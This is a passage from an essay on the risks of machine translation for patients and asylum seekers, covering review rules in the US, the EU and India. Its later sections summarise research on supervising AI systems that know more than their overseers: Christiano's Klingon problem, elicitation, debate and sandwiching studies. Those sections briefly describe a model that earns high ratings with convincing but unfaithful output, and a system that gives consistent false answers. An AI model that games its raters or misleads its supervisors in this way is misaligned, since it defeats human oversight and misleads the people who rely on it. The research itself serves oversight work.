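The patient who receives the Chinese page needs different help. A backtranslation would be in English, which the patient cannot read, and *Should I Share this Translation?* rules out backtranslation for the same reason for people reading a translation in their own language. An explanation or a question-answer table would have to be in Chinese. The transcripts in Han and colleagues' experiment mainly helped participants with intermediate French, so an English original would be of little use to a patient who knows no English.

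Highlights may suit patients better than physicians, because patients can at least read the highlighted words. A patient could not tell from a highlight what the original said, but could ask about the marked phrase before leaving, or later call the number that discharge instructions normally include for questions. Calling would help only if someone who speaks Chinese could answer. Neither Mehandru and colleagues nor AskQE tested any aid on the people who receive the translations.

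## Who should decide what counts as low-risk

A hospital can measure how many harmful sentences get past its checks, but it still has to decide how many it will tolerate. Whoever calls a kind of text low-risk is making that decision, because no bilingual reader checks low-risk text before it goes out. That person is in effect choosing the cost of harm in the review rule.

Suppose a hospital's appointment letters contain 10,000 machine-translated sentences a year, and one in 500 has an error that would make a patient miss treatment or arrive unprepared. A manager who labels the letters low-risk saves the hospital translators' time but accepts about 20 such errors a year, which harm the patients. Two managers could agree on that number and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, so better measurement would not settle the question.

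Whoever decides what counts as low-risk should know what could happen to someone who acts on a wrong translation, and the error rate for that language and kind of text. They should also bear some of the harm, so that they have a reason to weigh it properly.

### Seven candidates

The user has the best claim to decide what counts as low-risk when the risk is their own. A tourist reading a menu knows about their nut allergy, can't wait for a translator and shouldn't need anyone's permission. But users rarely know how often the software is wrong. Without an aid, the English speakers in *Should I Share this Translation?* would have shared about half of the bad translations. The user's claim is also weaker when someone else will act on the message, as when a landlord texts a tenant about a gas leak.

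Clinicians, lawyers and caseworkers know more about the stakes. A kidney specialist can tell which medicine a patient could safely take for another week and which could kill them. They can also judge the case in front of them, as the clinicians in the interviews did. But they know less about the error rate. Deng and colleagues warn that users may not lower their trust when they switch from a language that software handles well to one it handles badly. A physician used to good results in Spanish might trust a Somali translation just as much, though it's far more likely to contain a serious error.

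Professionals who can be held liable for a bad translation bear some of the harm it causes. A nephrologist told Deng and colleagues that getting a patient's consent would require a human translator, because "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate." But a physician who is worried about blame may withhold a translation that would have done more good than harm, because a wrong Chinese page is probably more likely to bring blame than an English page that the patient could not read.

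The institution is the only candidate that handles enough pages to measure an error rate in each language. It can pay for audits, control which software its staff use and withdraw a bad system everywhere at once. Clinicians in the interviews asked for tools that a hospital board or medical society had vetted, and Deng and colleagues describe the usual advice, to use translation software cautiously, as vague. However, the institution has a financial interest in labelling texts low-risk. It saves a translator's fee immediately, while the harm comes later, to patients who may never learn that the translation was wrong. Lawsuits and fines make the institution pay for some of that harm, but only when somebody traces the error.

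The developer knows the software best and can test it in many languages before anyone uses it. The developer also knows when an update has changed the output, but can't foresee every use. Someone might read a translated social media post out of curiosity, or a police officer might make an arrest because of it. The developer also earns more if customers believe its product is safe for more purposes.

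A regulator has no product to sell and no translators to pay, and it can bind every hospital at once. But its rules outlast the evidence behind them. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, when it proposed its current rule, acknowledged that machine translation had become more accurate but concluded from a literature review that every study had found error rates too high for deployment. Reviewers for Carreras Tartak and colleagues have since given a language model's Spanish instructions almost perfect marks for safety. The department's conclusion now looks too harsh for Spanish, though about right for Somali.

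Professional translators read both texts, so they notice ambiguous words such as "hold" that a physician would miss. They are less sure of an error's medical consequences and may need a doctor's opinion in doubtful cases. Translators also earn money from reviewing, so they have a reason to call a text risky, just as a hospital has a reason to call it safe. And a translator who reads a page closely enough to classify it has already done much of the review.

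Recipients are the people most certain to bear the harm from a bad translation. They also know things nobody else does, such as which medicines they have at home and whether anyone there can help them read. A patient may prefer a clumsy translation tonight to a perfect one several days later. But recipients seldom know the error rate, and a tired patient who wants to go home may agree to whatever is offered. A hospital also can't base its policy for everyone on one patient's preference. It could put several patients who read its translations on the committee that sets the policy, and show them the error rates for their languages.

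| Candidate | Knows the stakes | Knows the error rate | Bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on the spot | Yes, for their own affairs | No | Only if they act on the text themselves |
| Professional | Yes, in their own field | Rarely | Partly, through liability |
| Institution | In general | Yes, if it audits | Partly, through lawsuits and fines |
| Developer | No | In tests, though seldom for the actual use | Little |
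| Regulator | In general | From published studies, which date | No |
| Professional translators | Partly | From experience | Little |
| Recipients | Yes, for their own lives | No | Yes |

Since nobody qualifies on all three counts, it makes sense to divide the decision. The institution can supply the error rates, clinicians and patients can judge how bad each kind of error would be, and a regulator can list uses that no institution may exempt. The physician on duty could always ask for more review than the policy requires, but it should be harder for them to allow less, because they would be relying on an error rate they cannot see.

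### The American health-care rule

Existing rules divide the decision in quite different ways. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and the rule on translation comes under it. In the text current to July 20, 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations sets three conditions, any one of which makes review by a qualified human translator compulsory:

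- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Nearly every discharge page would meet at least one of these conditions. A dose has to be accurate, and "hold your warfarin" is technical language even though every word is short. A note about where to park might meet none of them.

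The hospital applies this test first, since it decides which pages to send to a translator. The government can overrule the hospital afterwards. Under the rule, the director of the health department's civil rights office must give substantial weight to the importance of "the particular communication at issue" when judging whether a hospital has given patients meaningful access. The director also considers how well the hospital's written procedures work. Patients can complain to that office.

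Hospitals had less to classify under an earlier version of the rule. Slator's *US Endorses Post-Edited Machine Translation Obamacare Rules* quotes the department as saying that providers that used only automatic translation for written documents had to have a qualified translator check and edit the result. The current wording lets hospitals skip the translator for some text, so they now have to decide which text qualifies.

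The law is less settled on spoken translation by AI, which it neither clearly includes nor excludes, according to Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services*. Hospitals must offer a qualified interpreter, who needs proven ability in both languages and must follow ethical principles such as confidentiality. The regulators wrote that definition with people in mind, and it is hard to apply to software.

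### Federal agencies since 2025

By contrast, the federal government has loosened the rules for its own services. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language and revoked an order from 2000 that had directed agencies to improve access for people with limited English. In April, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance on the subject.

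The Attorney General then sent agencies a memo, the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). It lets agency heads decide which services their missions require in other languages, and encourages them to consider offering the others only in English where the law allows. It also encourages "responsible use" of AI and machine translation to save money. Agencies should translate "mission critical" information accurately, but the memo does not require a human to check the translations. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) contrasts this with the government's translation guide, which calls for human review.

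That guide, *Introduction to translation technology*, recommends the European Commission's translation tool for getting the gist of a text or producing a first draft of a human-quality translation. It also refers readers to LEP.gov for further help, but the Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) announced that the department had suspended that site pending new guidance.

The memo also tells agencies to add a note to translations saying that the English version is authoritative. Such notes are common in legal documents and give everyone one text to refer to. But if a benefits notice gives the wrong deadline in Vietnamese, the note means that the English date applies, even though the person who needed the translation can't read it. That person then bears the consequences of a mistake made by software the agency chose.

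The memo also makes such a mistake harder to contest. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin in programs that receive federal money. Regulations under it had also covered disparate impact, where a policy unintentionally harms one group more than others. The Department of Justice announced that it would no longer rely on those regulations and directed other agencies to do the same. A careless translation policy usually causes this kind of unintended harm, and hardly anyone could prove that an agency had chosen poor software in order to discriminate.

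Fourteen state attorneys general dispute this reading. They argue in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that protections against unjustified disparate impact remain enforceable and that a president or agency cannot rewrite laws that Congress passed. People in those states may therefore still be able to seek state enforcement, at least against bodies that state law covers.

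None of this releases hospitals from the health-care rule. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the order and the memo apply only to federal agencies and do not change the duties of organizations that receive federal money. But those organizations have lost advice on how to meet their duties. For example, Quintero Bonilla (2026), in *Crece la incertidumbre para millones de inmigrantes*, reports that in July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its 2011 guidance, which explained how the organizations it funds could identify people's language needs. The EDU Ledger's *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (2026) reports that the two departments withdrew seven more civil rights documents in November, some of them on protections for pupils learning English.

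New Justice Department guidance followed on November 12, 2026. It tells agencies that they "should strive to operate solely in English", as quoted in Political Wire's *Justice Department Tells Agencies to Move to English-Only* (2026). Williams's *DOJ Publishes Memo About English as the Official Language* (2026) reports that the public can comment until January 11, 2027, so the guidance could still change.

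### Self-classification in the EU, and a court in India

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the developer make the first decision. It places strict duties on high-risk systems, including those intended for certain listed uses, such as helping officials examine asylum applications or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Under Article 6, the developer of a listed system may conclude that it is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This can apply, for example, to a system that does only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a later assessment. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

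The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, give the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task (Recital 53). The reasoning is that an official will still assess the case. But an official who can't read the original has only the translation to assess, so an error in it can decide the outcome without anyone noticing. In an asylum case, the initial documents may include the statement on which the whole claim depends.

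A provider that exempts its system must record its reasons and register the system in a public database. National authorities can demand the record and overrule the provider, and anyone can complain to them. However, the Act's right to an explanation of a decision covers only high-risk systems, so people affected by an exempted system lose that right. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules and dropping the registration requirement for exempted systems, so an agency buying such a system should check the text in force. Translating a hospital discharge page would normally fall outside the list, so no one would have to assess it under Article 6.

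India's Supreme Court is an example of an institution deciding for itself what counts as low-risk. In 2023, it invited companies to build a system that would transcribe its constitutional hearings in English and be able to translate the transcripts into the 22 languages listed in the constitution. In *Analyzing the Endeavours of the Supreme Court of India*, Verma (2023) argued that the system was high-risk by the standards of the EU's draft Act, because these hearings produce rulings that bind every court in the country. He also warned that the technology was much weaker in some languages than in others. Fourteen of the 22 languages scored 0 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 5 of how much data exists for training software, and none scored 5.

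The court planned to show the transcript on screens during hearings so lawyers could spot mistakes as they happened. Verma considered this a good safeguard for the transcripts and suggested that the court post its translations, mark them as unreliable, and ask lawyers to correct them. The screens alone would do little to help someone who later read a ruling in Santali, because people in the courtroom would have checked only the English.

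| Rule or project | Who classifies | Test | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US health-care rule | The hospital, then the regulator | Whether the text is critical, needs accuracy or has difficult language | Patients, by complaining to the civil rights office |
| US Justice Department memo | Heads of federal agencies | Whether the service is mission critical | In the department's view, people who can show intentional discrimination |
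| EU AI Act, Article 6 | The provider, then national authorities | Whether a listed system poses a significant risk of harm | Anyone, by complaining to a national authority |
| India's Supreme Court | The court, as buyer | The court's own requirements | Lawyers and others who can see the screens |

### One critical line in a routine text

The American memo classifies services by risk, and the EU's Act classifies systems by their intended purpose. A hospital that wants a simple policy would probably classify documents by type, treating consent forms as high-risk and appointment reminders as low-risk. But a reminder may tell the patient to arrive at eight, bring an insurance card and not take insulin that morning. An error in the insulin instruction could put the patient in intensive care, even though the rest of the reminder is routine.

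Even if such lines are uncommon, many documents will contain one. Suppose 3% of the sentences in supposedly low-risk documents are critical, spread at random. About 19% of seven-sentence pages and 46% of 20-sentence pages would then have at least one. Under a policy based on document type, all of these pages would go out unread.

Sorting by sentence works better than sorting by the name of the form. Software could send for review any page that mentions a medicine, a dose, a date, a negation or a reason to return to the hospital. The American health-care rule is closer to this approach, because its conditions concern the text. But the list of triggers needs care, because a search for drug names and digits would miss "Hold the kidney medicine".

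Checking the original text can't catch danger that the translation software has added. Israeli police made an arrest because "good morning" was mistranslated as something alarming, and any sensible policy would have classed the original as low-risk. A hospital therefore has to check both the source and the translation for alarming content. The police also needed their own rule against arresting anyone based on an unreviewed translation, however ordinary the original looked.

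A small error can be just as damaging in an asylum case. Andrew Deck's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (Rest of World, 2023) describes a Pashto-speaking refugee who told American interviewers that she had gone through an event alone. Her written statement seemed to say that others were with her, and a judge rejected her claim because the accounts did not match. A translator reviewing the documents found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we". Many reviewers would consider a wrong pronoun a minor error, which it is in most texts.

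A great deal can also depend on one word in a court order that few people would read closely. Verma cites a case involving the Indian businessman Anil Ambani, in which someone removed the word "not" from a Supreme Court order and two members of staff lost their jobs. The case did not involve translation software.

Few cases of harm from machine translation are publicly recorded, partly because somebody has to compare the translation with the original to discover an error. In the asylum case, a translator happened to do so. The best-known medical example, the instruction to keep taking the kidney medicine, comes from a translation that Khoong and colleagues produced for a study, so it shows potential harm rather than an actual injury. A hospital with no recorded incidents may have had some that went unnoticed because no one was looking for them.

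### When the alternative is no translation

The strongest argument against compulsory review is that a patient may be ready to leave at six in the morning, when no translator is available. If the physician is not allowed to hand over an unreviewed page, the patient may go home without instructions they can read, as most such patients did in the study that Wu and colleagues cite. Deng and colleagues describe machine translation as a cheap and efficient aid for under-resourced hospitals with few or no interpreters, and a strict rule would burden those hospitals most.

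An imperfect translation can be better than none. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients would miss an important warning if their page were in English. A machine translation might let eight of those 10 understand the warning but mislead three other patients about something equally serious. The number of patients harmed would then fall from 10 to five. If the translation misled nine others instead of three, the number would rise to 11. The discharge studies by Khoong, Martos and their colleagues graded translations and did not follow patients, so they can't show which of these outcomes is closer to the truth.

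The answer probably depends on the language, and in a way that weakens the objection. Interpreters tend to be hardest to find for rarer languages, which software also tends to translate worst. The family physician who turned to Google Translate in desperation told Deng and colleagues that this happened more often with rarer languages. The case for an unreviewed page is most convincing in Spanish, where errors are rare and translators are easier to find. The need is greater in Somali, but almost every page machine-translated into Somali in the Martos study had a clinically impactful error.

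Reviewing also takes less time than translating from scratch. The professionals who re-examined Russian translations for Popov and colleagues spent about six minutes on each passage. If a discharge page is as long as one or two of those passages, reviewing 50 pages a day would take five to 11 hours, roughly the work of one full-time translator. The same researchers put the cost of professional annotation at nearly $5 a passage, which suggests $5 to $10 a page. A qualified medical translator in the United States may well charge more, and the hospital would also have to pay someone to be on call at night. For many hospitals, finding a reviewer at the right hour may be a bigger problem than the total cost. Reviewers who work remotely for several hospitals could help.

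Much of the text does not need translating at the last minute. A hospital can have professionals translate its standard instructions for concussion or wound care once, leaving only the sentences written for the individual patient. But those sentences often contain the medication changes, which are the riskiest part.

The law also affects what happens without a translation. The Code of Federal Regulations requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to give patients meaningful access, and any language help this requires must be free, accurate and timely. A hospital can't lawfully give up on translation because review costs too much, so the realistic alternative to an unreviewed page should be a reviewed one. A federal agency following the 2025 memo may have more freedom to offer English only. If that agency had to have every translation reviewed, it might drop some translations instead, and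 the objection would be much stronger.

An emergency exception could meet part of the objection. The Code of Federal Regulations lets an untrained adult or a child interpret temporarily when there is an imminent threat and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. The interpreter who then arrives must confirm or add to what was said. The rule has no matching provision for machine-translated documents. It is hard to see why it should allow a child to interpret briefly in an emergency but not allow the brief use of translation software.

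A similar provision for written text could let the physician hand over an unreviewed page if nobody qualified was available, provided that a bilingual person checked it the next day and telephoned the patient about any mistake. That check would still come too late to prevent a wrong dose that evening, so the physician would need to explain the most urgent instructions through a telephone interpreter before the patient left, or keep the patient until an interpreter was free. A change to a blood thinner is a good reason to accept that delay.

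However, exceptions tend to grow. A hospital that may use unreviewed translations whenever it has no translator has less reason to hire one. It could guard against this by recording every use of the exception. If the record showed three uses a week for Somali, the need for a Somali translator would be predictable, and the hospital could no longer call each case an emergency.

### Consent and the means to contest

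Asking the patient seems a fair way to choose between a doubtful translation and none. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, patients may decline language help altogether or ask for an adult companion to interpret. But a request for a companion counts only if the patient makes it in private, with a qualified interpreter present and the companion out of the room. The companion must also agree, the hospital must document the arrangement, and relying on that person must be appropriate. These conditions protect patients from relatives who might pressure them or want to control what they hear.

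The same safeguards would be awkward for machine translation, because an interpreter who was present to obtain consent could also explain the page. A notice that professionals translated once into each language, in advance, would be more practical. It would say that software had translated the page and that nobody had checked it, and would give the number to call with questions. It should also give an error rate that patients can understand. For Chinese, the Martos study would support a warning that most pages from one such system contained a mistake that could affect care.

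The patient's consent is still not enough to decide whether a translation needs review. The rule requires review of a critical text even if the patient agrees to go without it. A patient whose only other choice is a page they cannot read has little freedom to refuse, and their agreement doesn't show that the hospital's staffing is reasonable. Consent is more meaningful when the hospital also offers a better option, such as a reviewed translation by the next afternoon.

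Patients also need a way to challenge a translation afterwards. To do so, they must know that software produced it, be able to reach someone who reads both languages, and be able to get the hospital to correct the page. Someone must also keep the original and the exact translation, since the software may translate the same text differently a month later. The refugee's translator could find the changed pronoun because she could compare the documents. On a discharge page, the hospital could print the English under each Chinese sentence. The patient might not be able to use it, but a bilingual relative, a pharmacist or the next doctor could see at once that "stop" had become "keep taking".

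## When no available expert can check the output

Every method described so far depends on a bilingual person to train a signal, measure its recall or audit the pages it lets through. Without one, a hospital could still generate quality scores and backtranslations, but it could not find out how many serious errors they miss, so it would have no basis for choosing a threshold.

Hospitals seldom face this problem in full, but people who study whale calls do. Anyone who relies on an AI system that has learned things no person knows may face it too.

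### The Klingon problem

Paul Christiano (2020), in *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem*, imagines developers who have plenty of English text and plenty of text in Klingon, an alien language. None of the texts match up, and nobody speaks both languages. The developers train one language model on the mixture, and it becomes fluent in both. The difficulty then arises in four steps:

1. The model learns to predict the next word. To do this well in Klingon, it has to pick up what a text is about. After a passage about a small pond animal, for example, it must expect the words that Klingon writers use for hopping.
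2. It learns similar things about the English word "frog". In that sense, it may "know" that the two words mean roughly the same.
3. Nothing in its training rewards it for reporting the connection. It has never had to predict an English translation after a Klingon sentence, because its training text contains none.
4. The developers could add a reward based on people's ratings of its translations. But the raters can't read Klingon, so they can reward only what sounds right. The model could earn high ratings with convincing English that has little to do with the source.

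Besides translating a sentence, Christiano wants the model to try its best to explain the Klingon, including what it is unsure of, for example that a word refers to an animal "kind of like a frog". He argues that existing methods for learning translation from unmatched texts can't do this and may not use everything the model has learned.

He considers this a safety problem because it could arise with any knowledge that a model has absorbed from data and cannot justify step by step. Suppose a model predicts that a business plan will make a lot of money but cannot explain why. The owner may fall behind competitors by ignoring the prediction, but can judge the model only by results if they follow it. A better-informed supervisor would not always help, because future models may learn things by experiment that no person knows.

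One established proposal for supervising such models is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Christiano doubts that it would work here. If one debater claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success", neither can settle the matter with a single quotation. They would have to combine weak evidence from many passages, and they could dispute the other words in each passage just as easily. The model may not even be able to cite the evidence, just as a fluent Spanish speaker can't list all the sentences from which they learned a word.

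### A helper that explains Klingon

Christiano offers what he calls a "vague hope". Nobody can check a translation from Klingon, but anyone can check which Klingon word came next in a text. His proposal uses the second kind of check to support the first:

1. Developers train a second model, the helper, to explain Klingon phrases in English.
2. A person who knows no Klingon reads part of a Klingon text with the helper's explanations and predicts the next word.
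3. The developers adjust the helper to make these predictions more accurate.
4. A person then uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and the developers train a translator on those judgments.

A commenter pointed out that the helper could succeed without explaining anything. If the next word in a list of fruit is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could give the person that word or invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, and either would produce the right prediction. Another commenter thought the predictions would still expose many false explanations, because a person misled about the meaning would often choose the wrong word.

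The scheme therefore needs to favor helpers that explain meanings over helpers that pass on answers, but Christiano says nobody has a credible way to specify such a preference for complex programs. In the comments, he concedes that he may have been too pessimistic about translation, where a crude preference for helpers that "mostly just explain the meaning of terms" might be enough.

Commenters proposed other ways around the problem. In one, two debaters would each write a whole English–Klingon dictionary, and a judge would then pick a random passage and decide which dictionary helped more. Christiano replied that this would take a lot of resources and that a dictionary captures only a small part of what a speaker knows. If the judge used a model that answers questions about meaning, and counted the model as helpful when it improved next-word predictions, the proposal would become the same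 as his own.

Another suggestion was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The researchers analyzed the Klingon phrase and concluded it roughly means". Christiano objected that the model would at best predict what human researchers would conclude, which may be less than it could work out itself. A third commenter proposed training a translator to produce Klingon that the language model rated as a likely continuation of a passage. This might produce good translations, but the commenter acknowledged that it would not make a model explain itself.

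### Looking for answers that fit together

Later researchers tried to draw out a model's knowledge without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe internal coherence maximization, which searches for a way to label each claim in a set true or false so that the labels fit together. A set of labels scores higher if the model can easily predict each label from all the others, and lower if it contains contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum correct.

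On mathematical solutions and common misconceptions, training a model on these labels worked as well as training it on the correct ones. When guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, the method was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human annotators. But when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, its accuracy was no better than chance, because the model had no way to discover that preference.

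If accuracy is a concept that a model readily applies to translations, this method might separate good Klingon translations from bad ones. However, the labels could also fit together around something else, such as how fluent the English is. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods under three harder conditions:

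- **A more noticeable feature than truth.** In some mathematics problems, the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one solution, whether or not it was correct.
- **Very few bad examples.** In one task, 99% or 100% of the computer commands in the training data were safe.
- **Questions with no definite answer.** The researchers mixed political opinions with mathematics to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions.

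No method did well reliably, and combining methods helped only partly. All three conditions would be normal in translation, where fluency is easier to notice than accuracy, serious errors are rare, and some phrases have no equivalent. Newer systems might do better, because the models were fairly small and the researchers tested a method related to Wen and colleagues' that needs less compute. But a user without labels would have no way to tell whether the method was measuring accuracy or fluency.

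### When unmatched texts can reveal a translation

*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) examines when it is possible to learn to translate without matched texts. Its approach considers many possible translators and chooses the one whose English output a language model scores as most plausible overall. GPT-3, for example, rated "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times as likely as the same sentence with "father".

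They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". A reader who knows no Welsh has four English sentences about what sharks, salmon and herring eat, one of which is "sharks eat sharks". "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it probably means "sharks". Apart from "bwytaodd", "eog" is the only other word that shares a sentence with "siarc", so it should be "salmon", which leaves "bennog" for "herring".

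The researchers turned this into a mathematical model in which each language describes a network of facts, such as which animal eats which. With at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that the chosen translator gets wrong is at most on the order of

log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of things the English texts describe, *r* is the number the other language describes, *d* is the average number of facts about each thing, and *m* is the number of sentences available for translation. The agreement between the two sets of facts, α, runs from 0 to 1.

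Collecting more sentences shrinks only the second term, because the first reflects ambiguity that more text cannot remove. If salmon and trout ate the same animals and had the same predators, a translator could swap them throughout and every sentence would remain plausible. Richer languages have fewer such ambiguities. If the agreement between the two languages fell by half, keeping the first term the same would take four times as many facts about each thing.

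A second model assumes that the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", is absent from both languages, and it requires no grammar or network of facts. A wrong translator will eventually produce some of that nonsense, which rules it out. The error falls as more text becomes available and rises with the complexity of the translators being considered.

Computer simulations with artificial languages supported both results. In one, the translator had to match nine things in the source with ten in English, which allows about 3.6 million combinations, and accuracy improved as the source language became richer. These results make the Klingon problem seem less hopeless. However, the theory assumes that a correct translator is among the candidates, and searching through all of them may be impossible in practice. A translator chosen because its output is plausible could also turn a true but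 surprising message into an ordinary one.

### The shuffle test

Even if someone produced a whale translator, they would still have to find out whether it worked. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose a test that needs only the English output:

1. Split each source text into segments, such as paragraphs or turns in a conversation.
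2. Translate every segment separately, so that the software cannot invent one connected story.
3. Put the translations in their original order, and also in ten random orders.
4. Have a language model compare the original order with each random one and choose the more coherent. Repeat each comparison with the two versions swapped, because some models favor whichever comes first.
5. Calculate the share of the 20 choices that favor the original order.

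If the original order wins 17 times, the score is 0.85. Guessing would give about 0.5. The test works because segments that the software has invented separately are no more likely to fit together in the order of the source than in any other order. In the researchers' imaginary whale conversation, a calf asks to dive and its mother answers that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, which makes sense only after the request.

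Paradise and colleagues tried the test where they could check the results. They had 15 OpenAI models translate 100 Wikipedia articles from ten languages with little online text, and used the English versions as references. They also had GPT-5 invent ten alien languages, each with a grammar, a culture and ten texts with English translations. GPT-5 judged the order of the segments, and GPT-4 scored the translations against the references. The table shows the correlation between the average shuffle scores and the average reference-based scores, where 1 is perfect.

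| Source texts | Correlation across translation models | Correlation across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Invented languages | 0.78 | 0.94 |

For individual Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54, so the test is better at ranking translators than at judging one page. Some of the disagreement comes from the references, since Wikipedia articles in different languages are rarely direct translations of each other. High correlations across models were also easier to get because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, which differ greatly in ability. The test was compared with another language model's score, not a bilingual person's judgment.

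The test does address a weakness in scores based on the English alone. When the models translated whole articles at once, a judge with no reference translation scored GPT-4o-mini higher than GPT-5. Yet many of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated translations scored 0 against the reference. One article in Santali, an Indian language, was about a railway line in Patna. GPT-3.5 turned it into an essay on wild animals, and GPT-4 wrote about a religion.

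A bad translator can still pass. Paradise and colleagues describe one that gets only numbers right. If each segment began with a higher number than the last, the original order would be obvious and the score could be perfect. Anyone reading the output would notice the errors, but subtler ones could also pass. A translator that confused "stop taking" with "keep taking" would still leave a discharge page in a sensible order, with the diagnosis first, then the medicines, then the follow-up visit. A perfect translation could also score only about 0.5 if, for example, cows just repeated "I'm here. Where are you?", because the order would hardly matter.

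A hospital could use the test to reject translation software for a language that nobody available can read. If many translated pages scored near 0.5 while their English originals scored well, the translations would probably be of little use. Even a high score would not show that a translation gave the correct dose.

People can also check a translation against what happens next. If a translator renders a whale's call as a suggestion to dive, researchers can see whether the whales dive. They could also play recorded calls to the animals, but Paradise and colleagues warn that this can do harm, citing sperm whales that broke off dives when they heard killer whales. A nurse who shares no language with a patient can test a translation more gently, by laying out the tablets and having the patient show which ones they will take that evening.

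### People supervising a more knowledgeable model

These tests look for regularities in the output, while another approach relies on people to question the system. In the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. One set of questions came from specialized exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and 100 without it.

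| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the chatbot | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the chatbot did better than either did alone. Participants asked the chatbot for separate facts, had it find quotations, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself.

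The experiment was small and counted only four people's answers for each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task, who had done far better than the others without help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which methods worked. Even when the group vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

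*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes the data and offers a less encouraging explanation. Many people may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the chatbot when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the system can correctly answer every question its user can. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more messages with the chatbot were less likely to be right. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

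The researchers then ran two experiments with two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that participants were unlikely to know. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, and the chatbot's initial answer was right for three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards, so they would have done better to accept its initial answer every time, which would have made them right 75% of the time.

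Half of these participants first read a language model's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it improved their accuracy when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. Questioning also helped some people. In 40 of the 72 cases where someone was right despite a wrong initial answer, they had exposed a contradiction or combined useful information from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot had simply changed its answer. A system that gave consistent false answers would produce fewer contradictions to find.

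In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had more time and access to the internet. They answered 48 questions, researching each for about 20 minutes after seeing GPT-4's answer and reasoning. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in one word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in the first case and "scream" in the other. Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

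| Group | Questions correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and its suggestions for research | 73% |
| No AI assistance (10 people) | 73% |
| Accepting GPT-4's answer every time | 75% |

Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them, even when they were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants treated any confirmed detail as support for the conclusion. A physician checking a backtranslation could make the same mistake, confirming the drug, dose and date but overlooking that "stop" had become "keep taking". The suggestions for research may have failed partly because they were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help.

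The group without AI was too small to support firm conclusions, but two of its ten members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. As a precaution, supervisors could form their own view before they see the system's answer, but recording an initial guess did not protect participants in the main experiment.

### Debate in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people and several AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as whether supersonic airliners had ever been in service. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

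Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. It did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%) among those who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Combining several people's judgments after a debate, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The gains from debate are real, but random guessing would be right half the time, and a hospital could not rely on a judge who was right 58% or even 65% of the time.

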